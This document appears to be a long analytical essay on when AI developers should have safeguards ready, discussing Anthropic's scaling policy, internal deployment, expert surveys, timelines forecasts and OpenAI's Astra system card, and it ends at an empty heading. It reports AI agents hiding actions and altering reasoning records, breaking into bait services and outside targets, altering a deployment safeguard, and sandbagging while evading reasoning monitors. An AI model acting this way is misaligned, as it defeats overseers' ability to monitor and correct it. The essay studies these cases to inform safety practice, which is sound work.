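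Security against theft by governments is the clearest case for starting early. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the level it called ASL-4 would need such security, and that this would take "multiple years of advance planning". One ability it expected at that level was autonomous AI research. Just over three years later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research, though it had redefined that threshold since 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the parameters. The delay suggests the security work began too late, although a company that keeps raising its standards will always look somewhat late.

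A developer can give a warning before it has proof. OpenAI didn't yet have enough evidence to say that Astra had reached the Critical level when it announced that Astra might. Such a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to build the safeguards.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy defined its safety margin in computing power instead of months. It used "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Anthropic intended the tests to give warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous.

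A sixfold buffer was enough even in the worst case. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the alarm should go off at 100. Anthropic might test at 99 units, just before the alarm would go off, and not test again until four times that, at 396. The alarm would then go off while the model was still below 600, so training could continue for a while as staff finished the tests. With a fourfold buffer, the danger would begin at 400, leaving almost no room.

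This works only if the alarm goes off sixfold early, and nobody could show that it did. For dangerous autonomy, the alarm was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. That rule is cautious, but showing that it gives a sixfold margin requires knowing at what level of ability the danger begins, which nobody has observed, and how ability grows up to that level. Better prompts and tools can also make a model more capable without further training.

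In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead, and thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates of how further training would change a model's results, but warned that it might need numerical predictions in future.

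Faster progress makes any fixed buffer less useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute a year, and a doubled pace with an 81-fold rise. Growing from 396 to 600 units of effective compute would take about 69 days at the ordinary pace and about 35 days at the doubled pace, which is too short for a serious laboratory study of biological risk.

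A rough margin is still better than none, and engineers often use a generous one because they don't know where a structure will fail. A generous margin does cause false alarms. By dropping the number, Anthropic avoided claiming a precision it didn't have, but it also left outsiders without a figure to check.

### Why internal use may be the real deadline

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, argued to reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026 that having safeguards ready on release day is too late if staff have already been using a dangerous model for weeks. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan said models inside the companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have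 About Regulating AI*, a paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

Investigating an incident afterwards is a poor substitute for having safeguards ready beforehand. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

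Companies reply that they sometimes have to switch safeguards off. A tester who wants to know how well a model can hack will learn little from one that refuses to try. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives this reason for the reduced safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It is a good reason to remove refusals and filters, but not to remove monitoring or weaken the isolation of the test environment. Both are needed more than usual when a model will attempt anything. Anthropic recognised this in its 2023 policy, where it promised automated monitoring of ASL-3 models even during internal attack tests. Yet Gioino reports that Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing in 2026.

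People inside the company are also a danger. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry restrict even a chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on use. This danger does not depend on public release, so release is the wrong deadline for addressing it.

Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, goes further by proposing that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. The public would then see what the companies were working with. But the rule would give a company a strong reason to release a dangerous model early so that it could use the model itself. Separate deadlines seem better, with monitoring and isolation due before internal use and defences against hostile customers due before release.

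### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models before everything is known about them is based on the idea that AI improves in steps. If each system resembles the next, and some faults appear only in use, then using the current system is the best way to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with a world in which AGI arrives in one jump and people can only practise for that moment. OpenAI now considers its decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, more cautious than the model's abilities warranted.

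OpenAI began giving developers access to its models in 2020 and found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A company that had spent those years perfecting defences against the feared forms would have prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI drew the same lesson from failures it saw in limited internal use of a long-running model. It restored limited access only after adding monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions and giving users more control.

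However, learning from failures works only if the failures are tolerable. Suppose a model completes 3 million tasks without a given kind of failure. If those tasks are typical of future ones, standard statistics give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures across a billion tasks a year. A company could tolerate 1,000 rude emails and fix the fault, but even one released pathogen is too many, and a trial large enough to prove that the rate is acceptable could itself cause the outbreak.

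The assumption that each system resembles the next may also fail. Testers can't learn much about a model that can deceive them from one too weak to do so. Amodei made a related point about calls for a pause in 2023. Studying the alignment of the models of that time seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Gradual release is a good way to find faults only if their worst effects are bearable. A developer can often make them bearable by limiting the system's access. For example, an agent that can only read a hospital's records can reveal many faults without being able to change a prescription. Each new permission needs its own decision, because success with limited access shows little about what the agent will do with more power.

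### Competition and Anthropic's dropped promise

All these arguments may persuade a company that its safeguards are due now, but not that it should stop if they aren't ready. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, and Anthropic now gives this argument against pausing alone:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers.
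2. If one developer paused, others with weaker protections would carry on.
3. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

A company that paused alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

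The first premise is right. The second is plausible, though it depends on guesses about what rivals would do. The third is the weakest, because it leaves out how a company's own progress affects everyone else. In November 2026 Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies, replies that the leader also pushes others to race on capabilities at the same time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also notes Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being first. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by slowing down than the argument requires.

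Another problem with this argument is that nearly every company can point to a rival that is slightly less careful. If the argument justifies Anthropic in continuing, it justifies nearly all the others too, and nobody stops.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, defends it on different grounds. He thinks nobody knows enough to write good binding rules years ahead, so strict promises can force a company into expensive measures that do little for safety. He also argues that the old promise distorted the company's judgement by putting staff under pressure to find that a model wasn't too dangerous, since finding that it was could force a damaging halt. In his view, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as with the filters Anthropic built against biological misuse.

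Karnofsky is probably right about the pressure. Removing the halt makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also makes the admission matter less. Another remedy would be to keep the halt and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for changing the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it later. His main complaint is that people now have less reason to believe the next promise from any AI company, because employees had told outsiders that this one was firm and Anthropic had benefited from that impression. This loss of trust makes it harder to negotiate the joint slowdown that Anthropic says it wants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but should still answer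 for having made the promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, agrees that the earlier statements showed poor judgement.

Chris Painter of METR worries more about the lack of a fixed point at which work stops. Without one, danger could build up slowly, with no single moment that raises alarm.

Mowshowitz also points out that the previous version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protection, whereas the new version lets Anthropic be the first to pass it. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own protections are worse. The first condition will rarely apply if, as Amodei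 says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires detailed knowledge of rivals' safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

These conditions allow Anthropic to delay voluntarily, and its six-week delay in November shows that it sometimes will, but rivals cannot rely on it to do so. The two companies have since moved towards joint action. Amodei wants common standards and limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to include authoritarian governments. OpenAI proposes government-backed collective action by the leading companies.

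### When a delay is worth its cost

A company deciding whether to wait for a safeguard can compare the risk that the delay removes with the risk that it adds. The delay is worth it if:

*(fall in risk from its own model − rise in risk from rivals) × damage > cost of the delay*

In another invented example, a three-month delay would let a company finish a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, reducing expected losses by $1 billion. The delay also creates a 20% chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, which would raise the chance of the same disaster by two percentage points. This adds 0.4 points of expected risk, or $400 million in expected losses, leaving a net benefit of $600 million. If the delay costs the company and its customers $450 million, it is worthwhile. If the rival had a 30% chance of taking the lead, the net benefit would fall to $400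 million, less than the cost of the delay.

The result depends heavily on the estimate for the rival, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to make that estimate high. The company should have to say which rival it means, how far behind that rival is, and which safeguards the rival lacks. Someone without a stake in the release should check its answers.

How much a delay reduces risk depends on what the company does with the time. Amodei's old question, "what would you do with the extra time?", is worth asking about any proposed delay. If a safeguard needs six months, a six-week delay may achieve very little unless the company also limits what the model can do in the meantime.

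The effect of a delay also depends on which activity stops. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. He estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only how much later the danger arrives. A six-week delay could still be worthwhile if it allowed security measures to be completed before there was a model worth stealing, even if it barely postponed the danger.

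If a disaster could end human control of the future, any plausible commercial cost of delay is small compared with the damage. Delay then passes the test if it lowers the risk from the company's own model by more than it raises the risk from rivals. A rule that binds every American developer would remove most of the added risk from rivals, but not the part from abroad. Amodei thinks a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume research as slowly as possible.

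## Expert surveys and forecasts

The arguments about timing depend on judgements about which safeguards are worth waiting for and how soon dangerous abilities will arrive. Researchers have polled experts on the first and tried to forecast the second. Employees of the leading companies have also given their views, some in a signed statement and others anonymously to reporters.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

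Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, collected the first systematic evidence of what experts want done before release. In April and May 2023 they approached 92 people and received 51 replies. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On the average statement, 85% agreed somewhat or strongly. These are the results that bear most on timing:

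| Companies should... | Agree | Strongly agree | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| assess a powerful model's risks before deployment | 98% | 92% | 51 |
| have and practise an emergency response plan | 96% | 71% | 51 |
| assess the risks before training a powerful model | 94% | 78% | 51 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 75% | 51 |
| deploy powerful models in stages | 92% | 49% | 51 |
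| treat internal deployment similarly to external deployment | 78% | 28% | 36 |
| notify a suitable government body before deployment | 73% | 25% | 51 |
| avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 22% | 37 |

The choice of sample probably explains much of this agreement. Schuett and colleagues picked people they regarded as leading experts on AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards people they already knew. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated is less likely to work in that field, to be invited or to respond. About half the respondents worked for AI companies, and none said they worked for a government. The 98% figure therefore reflects the views of a small community that already took the risks seriously, and it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

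The choice of whom to invite matters more than the missing replies. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed pausing, the 47 who supported it would still make up 51% of everyone invited.

Because the respondents were sympathetic, the weaker results are more informative. Only 28% strongly agreed that companies should treat internal use like release. The statement about avoiding big jumps in capability drew the most disagreement (16%), although the case for learning from gradual release depends on each system resembling the last. Company staff agreed with the 50 statements more than academics did overall, but they supported pausing less than other respondents did, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. The sample was small, so that difference could be due to chance.

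The wording also made it easy to agree. Respondents could decide what "sufficiently dangerous" meant, and the statement about pausing doesn't mention rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who later pushed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, is among the respondents who let the researchers name them. Individual answers were anonymous, so we can't tell how he responded, but he could have supported the general statement in 2023 and opposed a binding promise by one company in 2026 without contradicting himself.

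Schuett and colleagues also didn't specify when companies should adopt each measure. They point out that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two, and others of the time when AGI is close. The results support assessing a model before deploying it, but they don't show when a developer should start building the safeguards.

### Later surveys

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, out of 303 approached. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of harm, each scored separately: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. As of November 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues knew of no other study of expert consensus on AI safety practices.

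In an expert survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 70% and 86% of respondents thought risk assessments before deployment would be effective, depending on the harm. The range was 62% to 87% for outside audits before deployment and 51% to 78% for danger thresholds that trigger an immediate halt. Incident reporting was rated highest, at 70% to 91%. The survey also covered staged release and emergency drills, but neither is among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities.

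These figures are lower than those from 2023, but support did not necessarily fall. Experts may think a company should adopt a measure even if it would do little about a particular risk, such as discrimination. The samples also differed, and only 8% of the 2024 respondents worked in industry. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group.

A bigger problem is that respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator oversaw it. These assumptions exclude most of what goes wrong in practice. A survey of experts could not have revealed that OpenAI's automatic stop would fail in September 2026, but a drill might have.

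In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed experts about risks rather than particular safeguards for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. If organisations and governments added no new protections, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks, and at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

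Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. The risks also overlap, since a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings, so the percentages imply a lower chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 than the 85% that eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give. But the experts clearly expect safeguards to help without being enough, which is the usual reason for having a contingency plan.

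Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 questions, so it is hard to tell whether views have changed. Some of the ideas have lasted. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deployment thresholds and phased rollout as examples of good practice for AI agents. Its contributors came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, but they agreed the text through consultation and peer review, so there is no count of how many disagreed.

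### How much time is left

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of the pace of AI progress inside one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear measure of success, such as fixing a bug when an automatic test can confirm the fix.

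Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rough estimate that scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

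METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3. Suppose a dangerous ability was two years away at the old pace and its safeguard takes a year to build. If progress has doubled in speed, a developer who starts today will finish just in time. At 1.3 times the old pace, the ability arrives in about 18 months, leaving six months to spare. At three times, it arrives in eight months, four months before the safeguard is ready. This assumes that the dangerous ability improves in step with the benchmarks, which nobody has shown.

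METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

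In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Almost four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. If METR is right, the company lost some of the preparation time that an early warning is meant to provide.

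On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts based on METR's findings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

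Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, although people may overestimate this. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027. The range is fairly narrow, but several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The group wrote the update quickly and warns that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

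The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change and said they felt "somewhat more confident". At the time, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now believe it is.

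Lifland and Kokotajlo had earlier overestimated the pace of progress. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They then underestimated progress in 2026, so they could easily be off by a year again. They also want a pause, which readers may reasonably take into account. But a developer doesn't need to think 2027 is likely to prepare for it, because introducing a safeguard too late can do far more harm than introducing it too early.

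### What employees say

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They say the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

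The number of signatures is impressive, but it doesn't show how widely colleagues agree, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign. The statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when alarm was high. It also wasn't a revolt against management, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

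The statement suggests that some opinions inside the companies have changed. In 2023, company staff were the group least keen on notifying governments before a deployment, though the difference could have been due to chance. Three years later, many people in the same companies asked a government to help them slow down.

Supporting a measure in principle is also much easier than accepting it as law. In the 2023 survey, 98% of respondents wanted companies to commission outside audits of powerful models before deployment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals that would make such audits mandatory. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

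Some employees have gone further than the statement. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced AI, said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. He added that senior staff are generally the most worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If so, it would be wrong to dismiss the worry as coming from junior staff who know little about the most advanced systems.

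In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

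These sources are anonymous, "many" could mean almost any number, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. But the companies' replies did little to contradict them. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

Employees are also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In 2023, the experts had given the risk from internal models fairly little weight.

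## Controlled tests of safeguards before release

The employees who fear their companies' unreleased models are relying partly on internal tests that outsiders rarely see, though developers usually publish some of the results when they release a model to the public. A test before release can measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold, and each requires different conditions. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a bank's computers remove its refusals and give it good tools. They test whether it would break in unasked by giving it an ordinary job and an opportunity to do so. When they want to know whether a criminal could get its help, they leave the protections on and try to get past them.

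OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of all these kinds. OpenAI published it on 3 September, the day it released Astra. The card mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

In early August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. At the same time, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Confirming the rating took until 1 September.

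One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

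The most direct evidence came from long attempts on real software. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a copy of a web browser that lacked some of the official release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also took under 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

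Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, so it is unclear from the published evidence whether Astra meets it. OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because more time or better tools might have produced more successes, and wrongly rating a model Critical does much less harm than wrongly clearing it.

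Capability tests can also show that an existing safeguard is out of date. OpenAI asked both models to break 22 pieces of software modelled on parts of its internal systems. Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. OpenAI surrounds such software with further barriers, but a developer can't assume that the safeguards that contained its last model will contain its next one.

Safety training can make these scores misleadingly low. On 60 questions about the practical skills involved in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them, so OpenAI used a score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer.

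### How well the protections held

OpenAI tested the models Astra and Sol on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts designed to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. The test left out the filters that protect the public versions, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

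A failure rate of 8.5% is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may restrict or ban an account that keeps trying, but refusals can't be the only safeguard.

OpenAI and outside firms also attacked the model with its other safeguards in place. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. These tests are better evidence about the released product than the 91.5% figure, but are limited to what those firms could find in the time they had.

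Stricter protections also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

None of these percentages measures how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a disaster. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a way to estimate this. Testers would attack the safeguards, and the developer would estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, then use that estimate in a model of how much the AI system would help someone cause harm. A 90% refusal rate might be enough if each evasion took an expert a month, but nearly useless if it took an amateur an afternoon.

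### What Astra did when it could cheat

To test for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test that the agents involved had been attempting. As bait, it added a separate service that held the answer and that a model could break into with some effort. A well-behaved model should leave the bait alone, however often it fails at the real task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of tests, and in about 60% when OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version. Astra never attacked it and solved the real task 1.3% of the time.

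This is encouraging, since OpenAI did not build training exercises around this kind of bait, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. But as OpenAI acknowledges, a test with two planted services can't show how Astra would behave everywhere. AISI's results were less reassuring. It ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into public software. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, so clear rules evidently help a lot, though they can't cover every situation.

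OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding jobs from inside the company and had each model continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed code, and Astra altered the safeguard that was blocking the deployment. Halving the rate is progress, but at Astra's rate a million jobs would still produce about 630 serious flags, so a company that runs agents on that scale still needs monitoring.

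OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, because the agents were running with reduced safeguards. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figures or method for these tests, and testers working after an incident already know which attack to stop. The agents might also have tried something else if a safeguard had blocked them. If OpenAI is right, the incident is a strong argument for earlier deadlines, because the company already had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them where it needed them.

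### Whether monitors would notice

OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. OpenAI measured how well models could follow arbitrary rules about how they wrote their reasoning, because a model with that much control might also be able to hide something in it. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

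In another test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so the test shows that it can hide an ability but doesn't show that it would choose to. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. This threatens the system of capability thresholds, because if a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, its developer won't know that stronger safeguards are due.

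Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better, and caught every successful attack when OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the bait. Breaking into a service leaves obvious evidence, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an accidental one.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not disclosed, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

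### Which safeguards have to come first

The five measures against misuse in the August 2026 review from GovAI have very different deadlines:

| Measure | When the work has to happen | Evidence from tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Before pretraining | Effective and selective in AISI's tests on protein models | Fine-tuning may restore what the filter removed |
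| Later training | Before the model is finished | Astra refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks | Some jailbreaks still work |
| Monitoring | Design early, then adapt to the finished model | Monitors that saw Astra's actions caught every successful attack on the bait | Harm can happen before the monitor intervenes |
| Access control | Before outsiders get access | A change of access level greatly changes what Astra will do | An approved user's account can fall into the wrong hands |
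| Evaluations | Build the tests early, then run them at each stage | They led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical | The model may recognise the test |

Filtering has the earliest deadline because a mistake may force the developer to pretrain the model again. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse alignment methods, rates filtering as the most expensive way to control a model and the hardest to change later. Controls applied while the model runs are the cheapest and easiest to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experiments with pretraining data are costly, error-prone and slow to give results, which lengthens the lead time.

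A developer who is unsure about some dangerous material should probably leave it out of the training data at first. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could add the missing knowledge fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, though this would be expensive for an adversary. According to the paper, filtering is safer than relying on later training, because the safeguards that later training currently produces aren't robust.

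However, filtering is not enough by itself. *Position* notes that a model can still use information that someone supplies in the conversation, so a filter protects less when the model can search the web. Filtering would also probably have done little to limit Astra's hacking ability, which depends on the same programming knowledge that makes the model useful.

A developer has to finish the later stages of training before release but can build in options to use afterwards. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for higher-risk accounts. The stage at which a developer works on safety may also matter. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning.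 The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold, waiting until reinforcement learning to work on safety would be too late.

A developer can add monitoring last, but must leave time to prepare it before release. Some of OpenAI's filters check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. This activity differs between models, so engineers must train and tune a new filter for each one. Monitoring also depends on how customers connect to the model. For some requests to Astra, OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

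Access control is much easier to adjust. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI can therefore release a model with tight limits and relax them later without retraining it. The figures don't measure how well OpenAI vets defenders.

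### A penalty that taught concealment

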